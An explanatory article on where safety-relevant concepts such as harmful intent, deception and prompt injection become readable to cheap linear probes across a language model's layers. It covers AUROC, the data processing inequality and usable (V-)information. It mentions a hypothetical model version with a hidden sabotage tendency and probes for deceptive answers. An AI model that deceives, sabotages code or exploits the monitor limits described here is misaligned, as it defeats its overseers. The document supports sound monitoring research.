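# Where in a network safety-relevant concepts become readable to limited monitors

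## Activations, probes and monitors

A large language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the text. Probes are small classifiers that take activations as input. They can often detect whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive, but how well they do this depends on the layer. A probe trained on one of the first layers usually performs poorly, while one trained the same way on a layer halfway up the stack performs much better. A concept is readable at a layer if a specified kind of classifier can predict it from that layer's activations on examples outside its training data.

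Probing is a form of what *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls concept-based interpretability. The researcher picks a concept in advance and looks for the parts of the network that correspond to it. In the rival approach, reverse engineering, the researcher takes the network apart and tries to work out what each part does.

### From tokens to activations

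Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token, its embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many probing studies use, this vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers then work on it. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it:

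h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ − 1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation after layer ℓ at token position t, a(ℓ, t) is the output of attention and m(ℓ, t) is the output of the MLP. The vector h is called the residual stream. After layer 20 it is the sum of the embedding and forty attention and MLP outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information one layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The paper also reports hints that some components remove information by writing the negative of what they read. A probe at layer 20 therefore has access to nearly everything the first twenty layers wrote at that position, but its score alone cannot show which layer wrote the information it uses.

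Information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head scores how relevant each available position is, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions' streams. It then applies a linear transformation to that average and adds the result to the stream at the given position. In models that write text from left to right, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last token in a prompt is the only one whose activation can draw on the whole prompt.

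*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) shows why the token position matters. It uses pairs of transcripts in which the opening instruction describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The assistant's reply starts with the same words about Pluto in both, and the probe reads only the reply. The embeddings of those shared words are identical, so any difference between their activations must come through attention from the earlier text. Because the probe doesn't read the instruction, it cannot detect the word "deceptive" there, but the design cannot rule out that attention carries a trace of that word into the reply.

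### Training a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and the method has changed little since.

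Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a clear version of it. The task is to detect harmful requests, and the examples are the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words (one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks the same about a person). The model stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. Tsatsos runs every prompt through it, records the residual stream after one layer and averages it over the last eight tokens, which leaves one vector x per prompt. He standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and an offset b. The score of a prompt is

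s = w · x + b

and the estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training picks the w and b that give the labels high probability, with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

Some researchers build probes without fitting a classifier. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes for whether a model is in a test or in real use, each of which is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. Calculating this takes so little compute that the researchers could build a probe for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, or 480 in total.

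With 4,096 weights and fewer than 450 examples, a linear probe can separate almost any assignment of labels, even random ones, so success on the training data means very little. This is why the probes are trained with a penalty on large weights and tested on held-out examples. The way examples are held out also matters. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each pairing safe prompts with unsafe ones that share their alarming words, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. Across four models, the probes reached an AUROC (explained below; 0.5 is guessing) of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best classifier that used the text alone. Much of this apparent skill was specific to the first dataset. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, the same probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier fell to 0.640.

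### Log loss, accuracy and AUROC

Three measures of a probe's performance recur in this literature, and they can disagree.

Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the quantity that logistic regression minimises. For an example with label y (1 or 0) and predicted probability p it is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

averaged over all examples. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 pays 0.105. One that answers 0.5 pays 0.693, and one that gives the correct label only 0.1 pays 2.303. Log loss thus punishes confident errors heavily. It is also the measure on which the formal account of bounded readers rests.

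Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of a threshold, usually p = 0.5. It is misleading when one class is rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, for example, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. A threshold set on one dataset can also work poorly on another. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

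AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Bajwa and Poesio chose it to compare classifiers whose raw scores lie on different scales.

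AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which limits its usefulness because an operator must eventually choose one. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on realistic test sets, but with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

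AUROC also becomes less sensitive to class separation as it approaches 1. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread and their means lie d standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Separations of 1, 2 and 3 give AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. A curve of AUROC over layers can therefore look flat while the two classes are still moving apart.

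### Why safety monitors are bounded

A safety monitor in a public service has to check every request. A second language model could do this, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that it could double the cost of the service if it is about as capable as the first. A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one activation with a linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications and a sum. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors. A monitor meant to stop a harmful answer must also be fast enough to flag it before the user has read it.

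Labelled examples are also scarce, because real cases of deception or attack are rare and experts disagree about many of them. A few hundred examples are often enough to train a linear probe, and McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 from the setting where the probe would run improved it. A more flexible classifier can represent more complex patterns, but with so few examples it can also memorise them.

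These constraints make a monitor bounded, meaning it can apply only a limited set of functions to what it reads. A linear probe is the simplest case, and monitors in production, such as those Google has deployed in Gemini, are often somewhat more expressive. Even if an activation contains the answer, a bounded monitor can't use it unless one of the permitted functions can extract it.

### Safety-relevant concepts and their labels

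A concept is safety-relevant when its presence would give an operator a reason to step in. The most studied example is harmful intent in a request. Others are deception by the model and prompt injection, in which a web page or document the model processes contains instructions its user never gave. None of these has a natural unit of measurement. A probe learns whatever separates examples with one label from examples with the other, so the source of the labels determines what it detects.

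Most labels come from a person or another model reading the prompt or transcript and classifying it. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how high the stakes were from 1 to 10, and discarded examples rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They filtered their test data in the same way, so their test results are for fairly clear cases. These labels are easy to produce, and a good enough reader of the text could in principle reproduce them without using the model's activations.

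Other labels come from the model's behaviour. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a request is harmful and another to predict whether the model's response will be unsafe. In one example, a user asks for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refuses. The request probe correctly gives a high score, 0.998, and the response probe correctly gives a low one, 0.069. On a version of Llama, the response probe also reached an AUROC of 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it was doing more than recognising harmful requests. It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its response. However, its labels come from other AI models, so the probe learns any mistakes those models share.

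Work on deception mixes the two sources. In the Pluto pairs of Bajwa and Poesio, the reply breaks off before the assistant has stated anything false, so the label records only an instruction to deceive. Their best probe reached 0.992 on a test set with the same design, where only the context distinguishes honest from deceptive answers. On another test set, where the deceptive answers themselves contain the falsehood, the best result was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the difference in design explains the gap. Although both datasets are called "deception", a probe that works well on one evidently works poorly on the other.

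Researchers can label whether a cue influenced a model's answer by comparing runs with and without the cue, since neither the text nor a single response can show this. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading hint, such as an expert's supposed endorsement of a wrong answer. They labelled an example as influenced if the hint raised the probability of that answer by more than a set amount. They then trained a linear probe at the hint's last token to predict this label from a single run. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion and counts an example as positive only if the cue changes the model's answer.

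The same procedure would suit prompt injection, although a misleading hint is much milder than a hostile command. An operator who wants to block suspicious documents needs a text label marking whether an injected instruction is present. Detecting whether an agent has been hijacked requires labels from a comparison run, which shows whether the instruction changed what the model did.

### The layerwise curve

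A layerwise curve shows how well probes perform at each layer of a network, with one probe trained per layer. Performance is typically low in the early layers, then climbs to a peak or a long plateau, sometimes with a slight decline towards the end. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports such a curve for harmful behaviour by AI agents in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over both classes, rises through the early layers, peaks at 80.9 at layer 22 and ends at 79.0. For deception in Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio found a plateau, with AUROC at 0.996 or above from layer 11 to layer 20. Their curves for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, peaked at layers 20 and 19 respectively.

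The late decline plausibly occurs because a language model's last layers have to prepare the next token, which doesn't require them to keep harmfulness easy to read. Alain and Bengio saw almost no such decline in ResNet-50, an image classifier, where their probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to output. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

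The exact position of a peak is only a rough guide. Tsatsos reselected the best layer each time he held out a different group of prompts, and for Llama-3.1-8B the selected layer ranged from 12 to 23. Accuracy may also change little with depth. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), accuracy on 14 categories of harm varied by only about three percentage points across layers, less than the roughly eight-point difference between models. The models trained to follow instructions did better in later layers, while the base model, without that training, showed no trend.

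It is surprising that probe accuracy can rise in later layers, because the network computes each layer from the one before. The activations at layer 20, taken over all positions, therefore cannot contain anything about the prompt that was missing at layer 5. Attention can bring new information to a single position, which partly explains the rise for a probe that reads only the last token. It does not explain why image classifiers show the same pattern when the probe reads the whole layer.

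The rise also may not mark the place where the network computed the concept. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a probe reveals a correlation between activations and a property but does not show whether the model uses that property. A jump at layer 12 might mean that layer 12 computed that the request was harmful. An earlier layer might instead have computed this in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up, and layer 12 only rearranged it. The concept might also have been readable already at another token, and an attention head copied it across.

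## Why information about a concept cannot grow from layer to layer

A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a later layer cannot contain anything new about the prompt. The theorem uses Shannon's measure of information, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and it holds only under conditions that are easy to miss.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let Y be a label, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Its entropy measures how uncertain a reader is about Y before seeing any evidence:

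H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit. If half of all prompts are harmful, H(Y) is 1 bit; if a quarter are, it is 0.811. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Conditional entropy is also the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach from X. (The log loss of 0.693 for a coin-flip guess uses natural logarithms and equals 1 bit.) No probe can do better, so subtracting a probe's expected log loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derive this bound in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and show that how far it falls below the mutual information depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A low log loss therefore proves that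 the activations contain at least a certain amount of information about the label, but a probe with a high log loss may have failed to extract information that is there.

### The inequality and its proof

Take the chain

Y → X → A₁ → A₂

where X is the whole input and A₁ and A₂ are the activations of layers 1 and 2 at all token positions. The arrows mean that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The network computes layer 2 from layer 1 alone, so a reader who already has A₁ learns nothing more about Y from A₂. The inequality states that

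I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; A₁) ≥ I(Y; A₂)

The proof counts the information in A₁ and A₂ together in two ways. In each, one layer comes first and the other contributes whatever it adds:

I(Y; A₁, A₂) = I(Y; A₁) + I(Y; A₂ | A₁)

I(Y; A₁, A₂) = I(Y; A₂) + I(Y; A₁ | A₂)

The last term of the first line is zero, because A₂ adds nothing to A₁. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(Y; A₁) = I(Y; A₂) + I(Y; A₁ | A₂)

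Extra evidence never raises uncertainty on average, so the final term cannot be negative, and I(Y; A₁) is at least I(Y; A₂). The same argument applied to X and A₁ shows that I(Y; X) is at least I(Y; A₁).

That final term is also the exact amount of information about the label lost between the layers. It is zero when layer 2 is invertible, because the reader can then compute A₁ from A₂. It is also zero when layer 2 discards only details irrelevant to the label. For example, a layer that erased the difference between "Hello" and "hello" would not be invertible but would probably preserve the information about harmfulness.

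### Do language models lose any of their input?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer that generates text from left to right almost surely gives every prompt a different activation at the last token. A map that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective. The result holds even though some parts of a transformer destroy information. For example, normalisation maps vectors that differ only in scale to nearly the same output, and attention averages many vectors into one.

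The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. The model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and so is this function. It is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case, and one can be built by making an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initialisation then has zero probability of choosing weights in the zero-volume set, and the paper shows that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

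The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no two with the same last-token activation at any layer of any model they tested. They also recovered prompts exactly, using an algorithm that works through the text one position at a time and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position of a layer. Recovery from the last token alone is possible in principle, but they give no efficient method for it.

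The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately and then tested Llama and Qwen models at lower precision. No two prompts shared an activation at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits a few did, mostly in deeper layers. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that if the influence of position fades with distance, the final activations of a sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, since the activations can still differ before rounding, but after rounding they may be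 identical.

For ordinary prompts at ordinary precision, then, the inequality is probably very close to an equality, so mutual information would barely change with depth. This may hold all the way to the output, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from activations to the model's full list of next-token probabilities.

### A single position can gain information

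The inequality covers a whole layer at all positions. Most probes read only one position or an average over a few, and the information in what they read can grow from layer to layer. Suppose a model sees four two-word prompts equally often: "greet process", "greet person", "kill process" and "kill person". Only the last is harmful, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits.

Let the embedding at the second position be (1, 0) for "person" and (0, 0) for "process". A reader who sees "process" knows that the prompt is harmless, while one who sees "person" faces even odds, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so this position holds 0.311 of the label's 0.811 bits. In layer 1, an attention head at the second position attends to the first word and adds (0, 1) if it was "kill" and nothing if it was "greet". Each prompt now has its own vector at the second position, and only (1, 1)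 is harmful, so the position holds all 0.811 bits. The first position cannot attend to the second word, so its information about the label never increases.

| Information about the label, in bits | Embeddings | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Second position | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| Both positions | 0.811 | 0.811 |

The injectivity results count against explaining the whole rise of a last-token probe in this way. Nikolaou and colleagues found that different prompts already had different last-token activations after the first layer. If that holds generally, the last position contains all the information about the prompt after one layer, and later layers cannot add more, except where rounding had erased a small difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart after layer 1 and 0.620 apart after the last layer. Part of that growth only reflects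 longer vectors, since von Strauss found that such distances stay roughly stable once rescaled. Mutual information does not depend on the size of the gap in any case. Later attention layers can still help a probe by writing a fact more strongly or in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) gives a measured curve to compare with the example. It trains probes to predict how many tokens Qwen3-4B has left to write as it solves school maths problems. The error is high at the embeddings, where the probe sees only the current token and the information is missing. But most of the improvement comes in the middle third of the network, long after attention first had access to the earlier text. That part seems more likely to reflect a change in the information's form than the arrival of missing information.

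### Weights, sampling and side inputs

The chain from label to input to activations also assumes that the label affects the activations only through the input. This assumption can fail when the label depends on the model's weights. Suppose an operator runs one of two versions of a model, with even odds, and one of them has a hidden tendency to sabotage code. The label is which version is running. The prompt is the same either way, so it holds 0 bits about the label, but the activations may differ between the versions and hold up to 1 bit.

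Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, works out this case for systems that describe a model's activations in English. A reader who knows the weights gains nothing from the activations, because such a reader could compute them from the transcript. A reader who doesn't know the weights can gain something, because the activations also carry traces of the weights. If the transcript alone settles the label, as with "the user asks about trademark law", the advantage disappears. For such labels, and with weights that are independent of the conversation,

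I(Y; description) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; transcript) = H(Y)

The first step follows from the data processing inequality, since the description depends on the conversation only through the activation. The second step applies the same inequality one stage earlier. The final equality holds because the transcript determines Y.

This argument gives less support to ordinary probes than it may seem to. A developer usually trains and runs a probe on the same model, so the weights are constant. Apart from sampling, the prompt then contains all the information, in Shannon's sense, about whether a hint changes the model's answer, and an unlimited reader of the text could learn to predict it. The probe's practical advantage is that it doesn't need to simulate the model.

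Sampling limits how well any reader can predict a model's answer. If a model answers a certain prompt falsely in 30% of its samples, even a perfect reader of that prompt has 0.881 bits of uncertainty about whether the next answer will be false. The activations on the prompt cannot reduce this uncertainty, because the random draw comes later. Once the model has written part of the answer, activations at the new positions reflect the draw. The inequality still holds, because the new tokens are now part of the input. A fair comparison between a probe on the answer and a classifier on the text must therefore give the classifier those tokens too.

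Some networks also receive extra inputs at later layers. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) studies models that generate human movement from a sentence by removing noise step by step. One of them, MotionDiffuse, feeds the sentence into every layer, so a deep layer can contain information about the sentence that an earlier one lacked. The bound then applies only to the layer and the sentence taken together.

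Ghorbani mainly disputed the claim that such models "know more than they show". At each step the model computes an estimate of the finished movement from its activations and its other inputs, so the estimate cannot contain information that those lack. It could contain less, but a probe that does better on the activations doesn't prove this, since the information may only be easier to use there. When Ghorbani tuned both kinds of probe equally well, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01 on their respective scales. The exception was how fast jumping bodies fall, where early in the process the layers of a second model, MDM, explained about 8 percentage points more of the variance than the estimate alone.

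### Reading several layers at once

If one layer cannot contain more than an earlier one, a monitor might still hope to gain by reading several. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, prove that in Shannon's terms it cannot. They study robot controllers that read activations from a vision-language model and choose an action. Let C be a set of layers, A_C their activations taken together, and A_e the activations of the earliest layer in C. Then

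I(Y; A_C) = I(Y; A_e)

The proof applies the inequality in both directions. All the other layers can be computed from the earliest one by running the network forward, so the collection contains no more information about the concept than that layer. It also contains no less, because it includes the earliest layer. The proof requires each layer to be a deterministic function of only the layer before it.

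The theorem can't explain why 47 of the 54 layer combinations in Liu and colleagues' experiments did worse than the best single layer, although they use it to explain this. A combination that includes the best layer has at least as much Shannon information as that layer alone, yet 17 of 18 such combinations did worse. About half of all the combinations also did better than their own earliest layer alone, despite having exactly the same information. The differences must come from how easily the controller could learn to use what it was given, a possibility the paper acknowledges.

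A second sign of this in the paper comes from an estimator that Liu and colleagues trained to estimate the mutual information between each layer and the correct action. They write that the true quantity strictly falls with depth, although the inequality implies only that it cannot rise. But their estimates rose and fell with the robot's success rate, as one would expect if the estimator, itself a trained network, was measuring the information it could extract.

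The theorem fails for a probe at a single position, because the earliest layer at that position may not yet have received information from other tokens. The remaining-length probe in *How Much is Left?* had a lower error when it read all layers than when it read any single layer. This result alone does not show whether reading all layers added information or made the same information easier for the probe to use.

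### What the inequality means for probing

Alain and Bengio discussed the tension between the inequality and the layerwise curve when they introduced linear probes in 2016. They noted that a photograph of the savannah holds at most one bit about whether it shows a lion, and that no layer of a network can add to it. Yet their probes did better at deeper layers. To illustrate this, they printed a picture of a lion beside the image file's hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the picture. They concluded that networks distil representations that are useful for computation, and that information content is the wrong way to describe this process.

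In one of their experiments, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits, even though the network was untrained and its weights were still random. Probe accuracy can therefore rise from layer to layer when the layers have learned nothing about the digits and cannot have added information about them.

Pimentel and colleagues drew a more sceptical conclusion. They argued that a probe should estimate mutual information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They assumed that BERT, a language model from Google, gives every word in every sentence a different vector. In support, they noted that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. The later injectivity proof doesn't settle whether the assumption holds for BERT, which reads text in both directions. If it does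 hold, BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Looking for grammar in them by estimating mutual information is then "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from that ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, on labelling parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information, since under the same assumption they identify the word. But in six languages the probes did slightly worse with BERT. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed these theoretically impossible results to limited training data and called for a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

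Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because the measure allows unlimited work, including breaking the code. By this measure, a system that assigned each sentence its own arbitrary number would also match BERT on every label, though nobody would choose to build a classifier on those numbers. The reply seems right for bounded monitors, which cannot decrypt anything. It does not affect the mathematics of Pimentel and colleagues, because the disagreement is about what a probe should measure. Both groups end up asking how easily a reader can extract the information.

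## Information that a bounded reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made ease of extraction measurable by defining information relative to a reader. Mutual information measures the reduction in uncertainty for a reader who can apply any function. V-information, also called usable information, restricts the reader to functions from a chosen set V.

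### The predictive family

Each function in V takes an activation x and returns a probability for every label. It must also return probabilities when it receives no activation, a case written ∅. For a linear probe with two labels, V contains every function of the form

f[x] = σ(w · x + b),  f[∅] = σ(c)

where σ turns a score into a probability, as in logistic regression. Each choice of w, b and c gives one function.

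Xu and colleagues require a predictive family V to allow "optional ignorance". If a function in V can output a given probability distribution, V must also contain a function that outputs that distribution for every input, including no input. Linear probes meet this condition because, with the weights w set to zero, the bias b can be chosen to give the same probabilities every time.

A probe without the offset b cannot ignore the activations and still predict the base rate. Suppose a quarter of prompts are harmful and the activations are pure noise, symmetric around zero. Without the activations, the reader predicts a 0.25 probability of harm, and its average log loss is 0.811 bits. With them, the best this probe can do is set w to zero, which makes it predict 0.5 and raises the loss to 1 bit. The noise would appear to carry −0.189 bits of information.

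### V-entropy and V-information

The V-entropy of a label is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach without any input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can reach with X:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log f[X](Y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to label y. The infimum, inf, runs over all f in V. It works like a minimum, except that functions in V may only come arbitrarily close to it. V-information is the difference:

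I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The notation has an arrow because the quantity, unlike mutual information, depends on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is believed to be hard. A reader limited to fast algorithms therefore gets far more usable information about the product from the primes than the other way around.

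If V contains all functions, V-information equals mutual information. For a given x, the average log loss of f is the entropy H(Y | X = x) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and f[x]. This divergence is never negative and is zero when the two match. An unrestricted reader can match the true probabilities at every x, so its lowest average loss is Shannon's conditional entropy H(Y | X). The same argument without the input gives Shannon's entropy H(Y).

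V-information is also never negative. By optional ignorance, V contains a function that gives the best no-input prediction for every x. This function has an expected loss of H_V(Y), so the best function in V given X has an expected loss of at most H_V(Y). If X and Y are independent, V-information is zero for every family V.

Adding functions to V cannot raise either of the two entropies. Any probe with an offset can already match how often each label occurs, so H_V(Y) equals H(Y). A larger family therefore cannot lower V-information, which is at most the mutual information. For numerical labels, Xu and colleagues show that V-information under a suitable family of linear regressions equals R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of the label.

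### How processing creates usable information

The data processing inequality holds because a reader who has layer 1 can compute layer 2 and then do whatever a reader of layer 2 would do. A bounded reader may be unable to do both steps. Let t be the processing step and f the function that a reader applies to t(X). To do equally well from X, the reader needs a combined function that applies t and then f. V-information can rise from X to t(X) only if V lacks this combined function for some f in V.

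In the example Xu and colleagues give, X is a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher, and the public key is known. Like the encrypted document that Hewitt and colleagues described, it has the same mutual information with any label as the readable version. Now let V be a class of ordinary language-processing functions and let t be decryption. Then

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Decryption creates usable information because no function in V can break the cipher.

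The inequality fails because the reader is restricted, not because of log loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves that the inequality holds for any loss function with a finite set of possible answers, as long as the reader may use any decision rule.

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* describes a case closer to a trained probe. A box solves hard logic puzzles but prints its solutions with the invented words "blep" and "fren" in place of 1 and 0. A coin flip decided which word means which. The box has already done nearly all the computation, so a simple classifier only has to learn the translation, which it can do from a few solved examples. Mutual information doesn't capture this benefit, because the box's output contains no more information about the solution than the puzzle does.

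Xu and colleagues also measured a case where usable information varies although mutual information is constant. They generated videos of handwritten digits moving according to fixed rules, so that every pair of frames has the same mutual information. Using an image-prediction network as the predictive family, they could still recover the order of the frames from V-information when the frames were fewer than nine steps apart. Similarly, if a network's layers lose almost nothing about the prompt, mutual information with the prompt stays nearly constant across them, but the information a limited monitor can use may still vary.

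### A worked example: XOR

Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let the label y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Together, a and b determine y, so their mutual information with y is 1 bit.

A linear reader gives each input the score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. Its scores always satisfy

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The reader would need low scores on the left, where y is 0, and high scores on the right, where y is 1. Write g(z) = log₂(1 + e^z). The reader pays g(s) when y is 0 and g(−s) when y is 1, so its average loss is

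¼ [g(s(0, 0)) + g(s(1, 1)) + g(−s(0, 1)) + g(−s(1, 0))]

The four arguments of g add up to zero and g is convex, so its average over them is at least g(0) = 1 bit. Setting all weights to zero achieves this minimum. The label's entropy is also 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.

Now add a hidden layer with two units, h₁ = relu(a + b) and h₂ = relu(a + b − 1), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero.

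| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum h₁ − 2h₂ of the hidden units now equals the label. A linear reader with the score k(h₁ − 2h₂ − ½) has a log loss of log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)) bits on every example. It extracts 0.548 bits at k = 2 and 0.990 bits at k = 10, approaching 1 bit as k grows. The hidden layer discarded part of the input, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same hidden values. Mutual information with the label stayed at 1 bit, while linearly usable information rose from 0 to 1 bit.

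Accuracy on the raw bits differs from usable information. The rule "answer 1 if a + b is above ½" is a linear threshold, and it is right on three of the four inputs, or 75%. A logistic reader with this boundary must assign a high probability to the wrong label on the fourth. With scores of −1, 1, 1 and 3, for example, its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. AUROC is consistent with usable information here. It is 0.5 for every linear score because the two scores for each label have the same sum, which places one label's scores between the other's.

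A reader that applies the same threshold but can assign any probability to each side does extract information from the raw bits. It can assign 0 below the threshold and ⅔ above it, which yields 0.311 bits. A figure for usable information therefore means little unless the family of readers is stated with it.

*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) gives a name, the V-entropy gap, to the part of the uncertainty that comes from the reader's limits:

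H_V(Y | A) = H(Y | A) + gap

For a linear reader of the raw XOR bits, H(Y | A) is 0 and the gap is 1 bit. The equation also applies to a layerwise curve. If a language model keeps nearly all of the prompt's information, H(Y | A) hardly changes from layer to layer, so when a probe that reads every position improves with depth, it improves almost entirely because the gap shrinks.

### Estimating usable information from samples

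The definitions use averages over all possible examples, but a researcher has only N of them. The estimate that Xu and colleagues analyse replaces these averages with averages over the sample. They bound its error by a term that grows with the flexibility of the family and a term for sampling noise, and they work out one case in full, a linear regression with Gaussian errors and weights of norm at most 1:

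error ≤ (M / √(4N)) · (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))),  M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π

Here k_x and k_y are the largest norms of the activations and labels, and δ sets the confidence. With both norms at most 1, M is 5.838. For N = 10,000 the first factor is 0.0292, and for δ = 0.05 the second is 10.79, so the error is at most about 0.315 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The guarantee holds with at least 90% probability, since each of the two entropies has a 5% chance of breaking its bound. The printed constant looks slightly too small, because putting the paper's intermediate results into its general theorem gives a bound of 0.40 nats.

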